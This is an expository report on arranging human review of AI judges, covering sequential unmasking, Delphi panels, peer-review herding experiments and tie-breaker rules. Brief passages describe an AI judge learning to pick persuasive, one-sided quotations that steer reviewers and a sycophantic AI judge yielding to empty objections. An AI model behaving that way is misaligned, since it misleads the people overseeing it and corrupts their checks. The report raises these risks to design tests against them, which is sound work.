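In *linear sequential unmasking*, a forensic procedure, an examiner studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also restricts changes to the first analysis and requires the examiner to document them. Without this rule, an examiner might work backwards from the clear print and "find" its features in the smudge.

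An expanded version covers all the information an expert needs. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that experts start with the evidence itself, then see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant of the remaining information first. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) applies similar reasoning to jurors and thinks they should hear a recording before reading its transcript.

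The bridge company could adapt the procedure like this:

| Stage | The reviewer sees | The reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question and the answer "1931" | Which claims need checking and what kind of source would settle them |
| 2 | The sources the AI judge found, without comment | A verdict and a confidence level |
| 3 | The AI judge's reasoning and verdict | Any change of mind and the reason for it |

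The AI's verdict comes last because it is the least objective item and the most likely to bias the reviewer. The company can leave out stage 3 if it wants only the reviewer's own verdict. Stage 1 takes little time and gives the reviewer a standard for judging the AI's sources before they see those sources.

Even without a verdict, the order in which evidence appears can show what a computer has concluded. Police use automated fingerprint systems that search a database and list the most similar prints, usually with the best match at the top. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 fingerprint examiners thousands of these lists as part of their normal casework. Some lists included the matching print, and the researchers varied its position.

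The matching print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent less time on the comparison. They were more likely to make errors with prints near the top, even when the correct match was further down. The similarity scores made no difference. The examiners made the final decision themselves, but the order of the list showed them which print the computer had rated the most likely match.

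Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, point out that if 95 per cent of matches appear first in a fingerprint system's list of candidates, examiners may pay less attention to the rest or skip them. The Dutch national police, whose system they describe, let an examiner see the candidate print only after analysing the mark from the crime scene. Two more examiners then check any match without seeing earlier conclusions. In 2023 the police were also considering removing the scores and shuffling the list.

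Shuffling the faces may matter more than removing their scores. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 online participants compared a photograph of a robber with three similar faces, all presumably of innocent people. The faces carried randomly assigned computer confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber, rating its similarity 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But they were about equally likely to pick each face as the robber's. In a second task without scores, they most often picked whichever man had been randomly assigned a record of similar crimes. A designer therefore has to check everything on the screen for hints, including details unrelated to the AI.

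### Summaries and several AI opinions

An AI summary falls between raw evidence and a verdict because it condenses the sources but can favour one conclusion. *First Impressions* measured how a summary's position affects its influence. The researchers showed 278 people a description of each of four products, such as a camera, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order. They rewrote the summaries to be clearly positive or negative. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's opinion of an average product by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

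This pattern doesn't prove that people reasoned badly. Someone who has read the reviews may learn little from a summary of them, while someone who has read the summary can still learn details from the reviews. Opinions about products also have no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order makes people more accurate. It does suggest that a company should show reviewers the original sources before any summary if it wants them to form their own view.

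The company also shouldn't rely on reviewers to report how much a summary influenced them. Participants were more influenced by the summary than by the reviews in about 28 per cent of cases, but ranked the summary as more helpful in only about 16 per cent.

Showing several AI opinions is another way to avoid presenting a single verdict. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with 348 people who predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. After making their own prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time. On two of the three tasks, people who saw advice from three AIs were more accurate than those who saw advice from one. When predicting income, for example, their accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three AIs and 70.6 per cent with one. Five AIs were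 not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs strongly affected whether participants kept their answers. Participants who were right kept their answer 60 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task, when one of three AIs dissented from a wrong majority. They kept it only 21 to 42 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong. Unanimity also made people more willing to accept correct advice, so it could improve their final answers while making them worse at catching errors that the AIs shared. With five AIs, a single dissent also made people less likely to change their answers on two of the tasks. A three-to-two split lowered their confidence on two tasks and did not improve their accuracy on any task.

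A company can create agreement just by running copies of one model, which researchers warn could produce an "artificial majority". Even different language models share many errors, so reviewers could easily mistake three matching verdicts for three independent opinions. If the company shows a panel of AI verdicts, it should include any dissent and explain how closely related the models are.

### When the AI selects the evidence

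The main weakness of evidence-only displays is that the AI still decides what the reviewer sees. Suppose eight equally reliable sources date the bridge, three to 1931 and five to 1932. If the AI judge shows only the three that support 1931, the reviewer sees no evidence for 1932, even though every quotation is genuine and the screen contains no verdict.

The reviewer starts out undecided between the two years and assumes that each source independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right. After reading the three quotations, the reviewer should put the probability of 1931 at

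0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93 per cent.

With all eight sources, the probability would be only about 16 per cent. The reviewer has reasoned correctly and reached the wrong answer without seeing the AI's verdict. The two judgments are procedurally independent, but their errors are correlated because both rest on the sources the AI selected.

Jain and colleagues required quotations to match the web pages word for word, which prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. Their method also tied the evidence to the hidden verdict, because they chose it only from runs that had reached the AI's majority verdict. Among those runs, they picked the one scored highest by a second model trained on fact-checkers' preferences. When the AI was wrong, workers saw evidence from a run that had reached the wrong verdict, yet their accuracy didn't fall.

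That result is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the AI to look for evidence on both sides, and workers could see the other search results and do their own research. A reviewer in a hurry might read only the quotations. If developers reward an AI whenever reviewers agree with it, the AI could also learn to choose quotations that persuade them. The DeepMind experiments didn't test an AI that selects evidence to mislead.

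A company can make the selection less one-sided. Just removing it wouldn't solve the problem, because selection is probably much of what makes the display useful. In the ten-group experiment, workers were right 68.7 per cent of the time with unselected search results and 73.3 per cent when they also saw selected quotations, though the difference could be chance.

Disagreement between the AI judge's own runs is one source of opposing evidence. On the 280 difficult sentences, at least 38 per cent of the properly formatted runs reached the opposite verdict. The company could show a few quotations from runs on each side, in random order and without labels. This would take little extra work because the runs already exist. The display should be short, since workers gained nothing from the long debate display, and it should not give both sides equal space when nearly all the good evidence points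 one way.

If the runs nearly all agree, a separate system could gather the evidence before the AI judge reaches a verdict. Using a model from another developer might reduce shared errors, although both models may still rely on the same popular web page. The company should also let reviewers see the search queries and the results that the AI left out. A reviewer who notices that the AI never searched newspapers from 1932 can then search them.

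Reviewers can search at least once themselves before opening the AI's evidence. This takes longer, but they may find a source that the AI missed. The company may decide that the extra search isn't worth the time for a wrong bridge date, and reserve it for answers that could cause serious harm.

The company can test whether the AI's choice of evidence steers reviewers by preparing cases with known answers and removing the decisive source from the AI's selection. It would give one group of reviewers this incomplete evidence and have a second group work unaided. If the first group misses more errors, the selection is misleading them even though the verdict is hidden.

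## Exchanging judgments after both are recorded: Delphi panels and peer review

A reviewer and an AI judge who have each recorded a blind verdict can still learn from each other afterwards. Expert panels have exchanged judgments this way since the 1950s, and reviewers at academic conferences do something similar when they discuss a paper. Researchers have found in experiments on both that people's judgments usually converge, whether or not they become more accurate.

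### How a Delphi panel works

In the *Delphi method*, panel members answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed it at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the aim as the most reliable consensus that a group of experts can give. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, though nobody could check whether the right number lay within it.

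A typical panel goes through four steps:

1. Each member answers a questionnaire alone.
2. The organiser summarises the answers without names, usually as the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
3. Each member reads the summary and answers again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, the organiser invites anyone outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answer.
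4. After the last round, the organiser takes the median as the group's answer, even if members still disagree.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains these rules as remedies for problems with meetings. The person who talks most tends to sway a meeting, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know, so Delphi hides who gave which answer. Much of the talk in a meeting serves the members' own interests, so the organiser controls what passes between them. Groups also press dissenters to conform, so Delphi takes the median of all the final answers and doesn't require consensus.

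### Whether the answers improve

Dalkey tested the method on students, mostly from UCLA, with questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64 per cent of the changes were improvements. In each of the 11 groups, the median improved at least as often as it got worse, but the typical improvement was small.

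The comparison with meetings was less clear. In one experiment, groups that exchanged questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and groups that talked were more accurate on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, 23 people answered alone, answered again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and answered a third time after talking in groups of two or three. The questionnaire feedback improved the overall median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The discussion then improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8.

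Later studies mostly favour Delphi. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared it with other group methods. Delphi panels beat "statistical groups", whose members' separate answers are simply combined, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat groups that interacted in the ordinary way in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These counts give small and large experiments equal weight and ignore the size of each gain. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, so a company has more reason to adopt some structured procedure than to adopt Delphi in particular.

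### Agreement that outruns accuracy

Dalkey's data show how feedback can improve a group's answer. He divided the members into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers were usually more accurate. When the swingers moved towards the middle of the group, they shifted the group's average towards the holdouts' answers, and usually towards the truth. Becker's networks, in which accurate people revised least, improved for the same reason.

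But the swingers were mostly responding to the median. How far people moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the right answer, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. In the first round, the spread of a group's answers had been a useful warning, since average error rose in proportion to it. After feedback, the spread shrank by more than the error did, so groups with the same spread were further from the truth in the second round than in the first.

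Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, went further and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed answer part of this criticism by showing that panels often become more accurate, but they don't establish that a panel's final agreement is a good measure of its accuracy.

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care and discussed their judgments. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led each pair to the right answer, different pairs should also have moved closer together.

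Dalkey proposed reducing panel members' tendency to move towards the median by telling each member only where their answer ranked in the group. A member might learn, for example, that 80 per cent of the panel gave a lower number. This would give them a reason to reconsider without giving them a number to copy.

### Sharing reasons as well as numbers

In an experiment by Dalkey, giving panel members reasons they could check, as well as the numbers, did not make their answers more accurate. Members whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers were asked to explain why. The organisers summarised the explanations and sent them to the group with the median and quartiles, while a control group received only the numbers. In an earlier experiment that also circulated reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that, but without a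 control group it is unclear whether the reasons caused the decline.

These experiments were small, and the students were estimating things that none of them knew. Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa probably can't offer much more than another guess as a reason, whereas a reviewer who has found a newspaper notice from 1932 can settle the question with it. The groups studied by Navajas and colleagues, which talked face to face, did seem to gain from sharing arguments. Reasons are therefore most likely to help when they contain evidence that the other party lacks and can check.

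The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines Delphi's private answers with open discussion. Its developers include Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and Victoria Hemming. Each member first investigates the question and privately records a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The group then sees the estimates and discusses the evidence behind them. A facilitator helps by trying to clear up misunderstandings, but doesn't push for consensus. Members then privately estimate again, and the facilitator combines these second estimates mathematically.

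The developers tested the protocol on forecasts of geopolitical events and of conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and reported that estimates tended to improve after discussion. Comparing first and second estimates can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking about a question twice. Separating them requires a group that revises its estimates without discussing them.

Asking for a range is useful whether or not the members talk. Dalkey had two groups give low, middle and high estimates. After feedback, one group's median improved on 14 questions and worsened on 5, and the other's improved on 10 and worsened on 1. The first group beat a control group that gave single numbers on 12 of 20 questions, though that difference could be due to chance. A range also shows the other party how firmly someone holds an opinion. A reviewer who scores an answer "3, but anything from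 2 to 6" is likely to get a different reply than one who scores it "3, and certainly no more than 4".

### Hiding the author and hiding the other reviews

Scientific conferences ask several researchers to review each paper, and they can blind these reviewers in two ways. They can hide the authors' names, which is called *double-blind* review because the authors don't know the reviewers' names either, whereas in *single-blind* review the reviewers know who the authors are. They can also hide the reviewers' judgments from one another until everyone has submitted. A conference can do either without the other, but only hiding the judgments prevents one reviewer from copying another.

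Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the first kind of blindness at a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom saw the authors' names and institutions. Compared with reviewers who didn't see them, those who did had 1.63 times the odds of favourably reviewing a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times for a paper from a top university and 2.10 times for one from a top company. If a paper from a top company had a 25 per cent chance of being recommended by a reviewer who didn't know who wrote it, it would have a 41 per cent chance with a reviewer who did.

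Reviewers who saw the names had also asked to review 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions, so some may have known more about the work they reviewed. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Okike and others that avoids this problem. An orthopaedics journal sent reviewers a single fabricated paper, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were more favourable towards it.

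A good reputation may be evidence of good work, so neither experiment shows that the reviewers who saw the names were less accurate about real papers. But a name that every reviewer sees is a source of shared error. Two reviewers who never read each other's reviews can both overrate a weak paper because it comes from a famous laboratory.

The bridge company can reduce this risk by not telling the reviewer or the AI judge which chatbot wrote the answer, though the chatbot's style may still reveal it. Anonymous papers have the same problem. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote such papers with 40 to 50 per cent accuracy.

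### What reviewers do with other reviewers' scores

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested the second kind of blindness in a competition for small research awards. They recruited more than 240 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8 and then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", attributed to other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and always placed it entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers could then revise their scores, but the awards depended only on the first scores.

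Reviewers changed their score in 47 per cent of reviews, usually by one point, and all but one of the changes were towards the invented scores. Reviewers in a control condition, who saw only their own scores again, changed none of the 30, so the chance to reconsider doesn't explain the changes. Only the staff running the competition knew who the reviewers were, so the reviewers had little social reason to conform.

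The researchers made up the scores, so the reviewers' changes couldn't reflect anything real about the proposals. It was still reasonable for the reviewers to give the scores some weight, because they believed that several colleagues disagreed with them. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that under a standard statistical model, the reviewers would revise almost every time. The experiment shows that false information will influence experts if they have reason to trust it, as it might for the radiologists and mock jurors in earlier sections when an AI is wrong.

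After controlling for seniority, confidence and other factors, women also revised about 13 percentage points more often than men. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers revised about 24 points less often than others. Measured by how close their scores came to the average of the other reviewers, women's reviews were similar in quality to men's, and citations had almost no relation to quality. In Dalkey's groups, the people who revised less were usually more accurate, but the reviewers who revised less here gained influence for reasons that seem to have had little to do with accuracy.

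Reviewers also kept harsh scores more often than generous ones, lowering very good scores 64 per cent of the time but raising very bad ones only 24 per cent. A company that uses reviewers to catch errors might welcome this, because reviewers would then drop objections less readily than approvals after an exchange. But the grant reviewers were judging promising ideas, and reviewers who check facts may behave differently.

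### Who speaks first

Stelmakh and colleagues looked at a later stage, when reviewers who have already submitted their reviews discuss the paper. Working with the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order. If people follow the first speaker, the first group of papers should have done better.

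The requests worked well enough for a fair test. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussion had originally given an average score of 4.03 in the group where a favourable reviewer was asked to start, and 2.76 in the other group. The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. This difference is in the opposite direction to the prediction and could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −8 to 1 points).

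The discussions still changed reviewers' scores. The spread of scores on each paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score barely moved. Reviewers who opened the discussion moved towards the others, and the others moved towards them by enough to cancel the effect on the average.

This result is consistent with the grant experiment because the two trials compared different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared people who saw other scores with people who did not. At ICML, every reviewer could read all the reviews of a paper before the discussion, regardless of who opened it, so the first speaker revealed little new. The invented grant scores also all lay on one side of the reviewer's own, which pulled the reviewer in one direction, whereas the real ICML scores lay on both sides of the average, so the movements cancelled out. In both trials, experts moved towards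 scores they had seen. Stelmakh and colleagues also found that who speaks first hardly matters once everyone has committed to a view and read everyone else's.

In older laboratory studies, groups often adopted the first solution that someone proposed. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the first speakers in some of those studies had chosen to go first, and may have been unusually assertive. In one study that also picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence. The ICML result is also limited, because only about half of the discussions began with the reviewer whom the researchers had asked to start, and the trial didn't test what happens if reviewers discuss a paper before writing their reviews. The trial couldn't measure accuracy either, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

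### AI reviews and AI feedback at conferences

Machine-learning conferences have begun to add AI to this process. In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran a randomised trial in which language models commented on human reviews of papers submitted to its 2025 conference. After reviewers submitted their reviews, the system sent some of them private suggestions about vague remarks, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional language. Reviewers were free to ignore these suggestions.

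Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, who ran the trial, sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. They found that 27 per cent of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews, lengthening them by about 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. These results concern how clear and useful the reviews were, and don't show whether the conference made better decisions about papers.

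This is a human-first order, since the reviewers had committed to a view before the AI commented. But the AI assessed their reviews and gave no verdict on the paper, so it improved the reviewers' judgments without adding a separate judgment of the paper. If a review later reflected the AI's suggestions, an editor couldn't count them as independent support for the review.

For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI-written review to the first stage, alongside the human ones, but without a score or a recommendation to accept or reject. Leaving out the score removes an obvious anchor, but someone who reads the AI's list of faults before writing a review may check those faults and overlook others. A conference that wants independent reviews therefore has to hide the AI's text as well as its score until the human reviewers have submitted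 theirs.

### One exchange between a reviewer and an AI judge

The bridge company could run a small version of this procedure. Suppose a chatbot writes a short history of the bridge that names the designer, gives the length and says the bridge opened in 1931. The reviewer and the AI judge each score the history's accuracy from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's work.

1. *Sealed scores.* The reviewer finds the newspaper notice from 1932 and gives the answer 3. The AI judge confirms the designer and the length, finds a web page that gives 1931, and scores the answer 7. The software locks both scores.
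2. *Exchanged reasons.* The software sends each party the other's reasons and sources but removes the score, so neither has a number to copy or to meet halfway.
3. *Revised scores.* The reviewer had not checked the designer or the length, sees that both are right, and moves to 4. The AI judge reads the notice, accepts that the date is wrong, and moves to 5. Neither sees the other's revised score before giving its own.
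4. *The record.* The company saves all four numbers (3, 7, 4 and 5), along with the reasons for each change.

The average has fallen from 5 to 4.5 because the AI judge moved further than the reviewer. If *h* and *a* are the first scores of the human and the AI, and each moves a fraction *u* and *v* of the way towards the other, the new average is

(*h* + *a*) / 2 + (*u* − *v*)(*a* − *h*) / 2.

Here the reviewer moved a quarter of the way and the AI judge moved half, so the average changes by (0.25 − 0.5) × 4 / 2 = −0.5. The average always shifts towards whoever moves less. As in Dalkey's groups, the exchange improves the average only if that party was closer to the truth and the average doesn't move too far past the truth.

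The same first scores could also lead to other results. Suppose an expert later decides that the right score was 4.

| What happens in the exchange | Reviewer | AI judge | New average | Error of the average (1 before the exchange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond to new evidence | 3 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| They split the difference | 3 → 5 | 7 → 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The AI judge gives way | 3 → 3 | 7 → 3 | 3 | 1 |
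| The reviewer gives way | 3 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 7 | 3 |

In the last three rows, both parties end with the same score. A company that saved only the final scores would see two judges agreeing on 5, 3 or 7, and might take this as strong confirmation. The exchange that worked best is the only one in which the final scores differ. With both parties' initial and final scores, an auditor can see who changed their score and by how much, then read the reasons to check whether new evidence justified the change.

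One exchange is probably enough. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that panels converge most between the first and second rounds, so further rounds would add cost and perhaps only more conformity. The company can also skip the exchange when the first scores are close. Dalkey found that groups whose first answers were close together were more accurate on average, and that when a group's first answer was accurate, any change was likely to make it worse. This rule would miss an error that a reviewer and an AI judge both took from the same web page, so the company would need another check for shared errors.

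### Where the comparison with human panels breaks down

A reviewer and one AI judge make a very small panel. Dalkey found that the error of the group's median kept falling as he enlarged his groups, up to the largest size of 29, and much of Delphi's strength comes from this pooling. When only two judges disagree, neither view has a majority, and the median is the midpoint between them. A summary such as the average also reveals each judgment to the other member of the pair. If the reviewer gave 3 and learns that the average is 5, the AI must have given 7.

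For the same reason, the parties can't be anonymous to each other. The reviewer knows that the other reasons come from an AI and may therefore trust them too much or too little, as people did with estimates labelled as coming from an algorithm. The company could restore some anonymity by adding a second human reviewer and presenting everyone's reasons in one plain format. This would require another review, and the AI's style might still be recognisable.

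In Dalkey's groups, people who knew more tended to keep their answers, which is why convergence helped. But a sycophantic AI judge may give way to a polite objection that contains no evidence, which moves the average towards the reviewer whether or not the reviewer is right. The company can estimate how serious this problem is by sending the AI judge empty objections to verdicts the company knows are correct. If the AI drops its score from 7 to 3 in those tests, a similar drop in a real case should have little influence on the result.

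The AI may also be too persuasive. Delphi's designers wanted to limit the influence of whoever talks most, and an AI judge can write a long, fluent defence of any score in seconds. A tired reviewer may find it easier to agree than to answer every point. The company could set the same short length limit for both parties and require each reason to cite a source that the other can open. In the bridge case, this rule would allow "a newspaper from May 1932 reports the opening" but not "the date is consistent with the general historical record".

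## Settling disagreements: tie-breakers, averages and routing

After exchanging reasons, the reviewer may still call the bridge answer unsound while the AI judge calls it sound. The company then needs a rule to decide which verdict stands. Some rules need no past data, while others need cases with known answers to show how accurate each judge is.

| Rule | In the bridge case | What the company needs |
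|---|---|---|
| The original reviewer revises | The reviewer sees "sound, 90%" and keeps or changes "unsound" | No past data |
| A second person breaks the tie | Another reviewer checks the date, and that verdict stands | No past data, but more reviewers |
| Average or weight the two | Scores of 3 and 7 become 5, or 6 if the AI's score counts three times as much | Nothing for a plain average; known answers to set weights |
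| The more confident judge decides | A reviewer at 95% overrules an AI judge at 90% | Confidence levels from both, and known answers to check them |
| Routing | The AI's verdict stands unless its confidence is below a cut-off, when the reviewer's stands | The AI's confidence, and known answers to set the cut-off |

None of these rules helps when both judges make the same mistake. When they disagree on a pass-or-fail verdict, exactly one is right, so the quality of a rule depends on how often it sides with the reviewer when the reviewer is right and how often it sides with the AI when the AI is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show mathematically that whether a pair can outperform both its members depends on how well each corrects the other's errors. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule generally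 can't outperform both judges if it considers only each judge's overall accuracy. It needs information about the case itself, such as a confidence level or a further opinion.

### Blind judgments with a human tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared a tie-breaker with ordinary AI advice. They used ten existing datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, including skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, hotel reviews and predictions of rearrest. With the tie-breaker, one person and the AI judge a case without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither verdict decides. With advice, one person gets the AI's verdict and has the final say. Some of the advised people gave an answer before seeing the AI's verdict, and others saw it from the start.

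The tie-breaker scheme was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. The scheme also needs more staff, since 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset, according to the paper's results section. The lowest figure in its table of costs is 20 per cent.

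Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations from the AI. The tie-breaker scheme beat them in 11 of 16 comparisons, roughly tied in two and lost in three. Three of the wins are weaker evidence, because those displays explained the case without giving the AI's verdict. All three losses came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time on that task, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

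The two schemes differ most in how they settle disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Advised person | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI twice as often, but they also let through more than half of the AI errors that the first person had caught. When the AI was right, the tie-breaker scheme was right 10.4 percentage points more often than advised people. When the AI was wrong, the scheme was right 11.9 points less often than advised people and 17.2 points less often than people working alone. An advised person can reject an AI error alone, but the tie-breaker scheme requires two people to reject it separately.

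The scheme did better than advice overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. After weighting by how often each situation arose, its gain over advice was about 8.0 points when the AI was right (0.77 × 10.4), and its loss was about 2.7 points when the AI was wrong (0.23 × 11.9). A company that considers missing an AI error more than about three times as bad as wrongly overruling the AI should therefore prefer advice. Alternatively, it could keep the tie-breaker and investigate a sample of the objections the tie-breaker dismissed, since the first reviewer's blind verdict is still on file.

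This was a reanalysis of datasets in which nobody had broken a tie. The researchers took verdicts that people had recorded without AI and worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided. A real tie-breaker would probably know that the first two judges disagreed, and might look harder at the case or defer to the AI. A company that wants results like these should hide both verdicts from the tie-breaker and, if possible, mix in cases on which the first two judges agreed.

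### The arithmetic of a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of each scheme. Write *p* for the accuracy of each person and *m* for the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent,

tie-breaker accuracy = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*.

The first term covers cases that the reviewer and the AI both get right. The second covers those where only the reviewer is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and the third those where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. For advice, write *t* for the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt and *f* for the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. Then

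advice accuracy = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*mt*.

Suppose the bridge company's reviewers are right on 75 per cent of answers and its AI judge on 85 per cent. Both are right on 63.75 per cent, only the reviewer on 11.25, only the AI on 21.25, and neither on 3.75. The figures that follow are an illustration, not results from the paper, and combine these invented accuracies with the rates at which real people settled disagreements.

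| Rule | Picks the right verdict when only the reviewer was right | Picks the right verdict when only the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer revises after AI advice | 80% | 34% | 80.0% |
| Tie-breaker, at the observed rates | 47% | 71% | 84.1% |
| Tie-breaker, if all errors were independent | 75% | 75% | 88.1% |
| AI alone | 0% | 100% | 85.0% |

If errors were independent, the tie-breaker scheme would be about three points more accurate than the AI, but at the observed rates it is slightly less accurate. An independent tie-breaker would be right 75 per cent of the time whatever the first two judges had said, but real tie-breakers were right only 47 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. People tend to err on the same cases as the AI, even when another person has already judged the case correctly.

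The effect is clearest when two people outvote the AI. If their errors were independent, they would outvote it on about 138 of 1,000 answers and be right on 84 of those. At the observed rates, they would outvote it on about 115 and be right on only 53. The company would therefore do better to follow the AI in these cases, even though the two people reached the same conclusion without consulting each other.

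Even when errors are independent, a human tie-breaker can't improve on an AI that is accurate enough. Two people who are each right 75 per cent of the time are right in 90 per cent of the cases where they agree (0.5625 / 0.625). Outvoting the AI therefore raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than 90 per cent of the time.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found this shortfall in practice. It compared the scheme with a majority vote of three people in six datasets. The scheme was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. In five of them, people agreed with one another more than with the AI, after allowing for chance, so a second person added less than a full extra vote.

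The scheme is therefore a good replacement for a panel of people. In the bridge example, it would use an average of 1.3 people per answer, while a majority vote that calls in a third person only when the first two disagree would use 2.4. If errors are independent, the scheme would also be more accurate than the majority vote, at 88.1 per cent against 84.4. A company that already trusts its AI to decide alone can't expect the same benefit.

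### Why advised people settle disagreements badly

People can misuse advice because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they accept too much or too little of it. Berger and colleagues separate these problems with *signal detection theory*, which describes how well someone picks out a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. *Discrimination* measures how much more readily a person accepts correct advice than wrong advice, and *response bias* measures their general reluctance to accept any. The formulas are

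discrimination = *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*), and response bias = −½[*z*(*t*) + *z*(*f*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero.

People given advice adopted 34 per cent of correct opposing advice and 20 per cent of wrong opposing advice. This gives a discrimination of 0.43, which means they could barely tell good advice from bad. A score of zero would mean they couldn't tell the difference, and someone who accepted 70 per cent of correct advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice would score about 1.05. The advised group's bias of 0.63 means they were also reluctant to take opposing advice, whether it was correct or wrong.

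Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The same calculation gives them a discrimination of 0.48 and a bias of −0.31. On these averages, they were hardly better at telling when the AI was right, but they sided with it more often, perhaps because they had no earlier answer to defend. The averages hide differences between datasets, and the researchers had to infer some of the advice rates by comparing separate groups of people. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the scheme's advantage comes from giving more weight to an AI that is usually right.

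The model also shows when each rule should win:

- If the AI is much more accurate than the reviewers, advice can win, provided that people accept it readily. The AI was right about 87 per cent of the hotel reviews, so people who were right about 51 per cent could have matched or beaten the tie-breaker scheme just by accepting more advice.
- If the reviewers are more accurate than the AI, the tie-breaker usually wins. Advised people can match it only if they are sceptical of the AI in general and good at spotting the few cases where it is right and they are wrong.
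- If both are about equally accurate, the result depends on how accurate that is. When both are very accurate, the tie-breaker is hard to beat. When both are mediocre, even a modest ability to recognise good advice can be enough.

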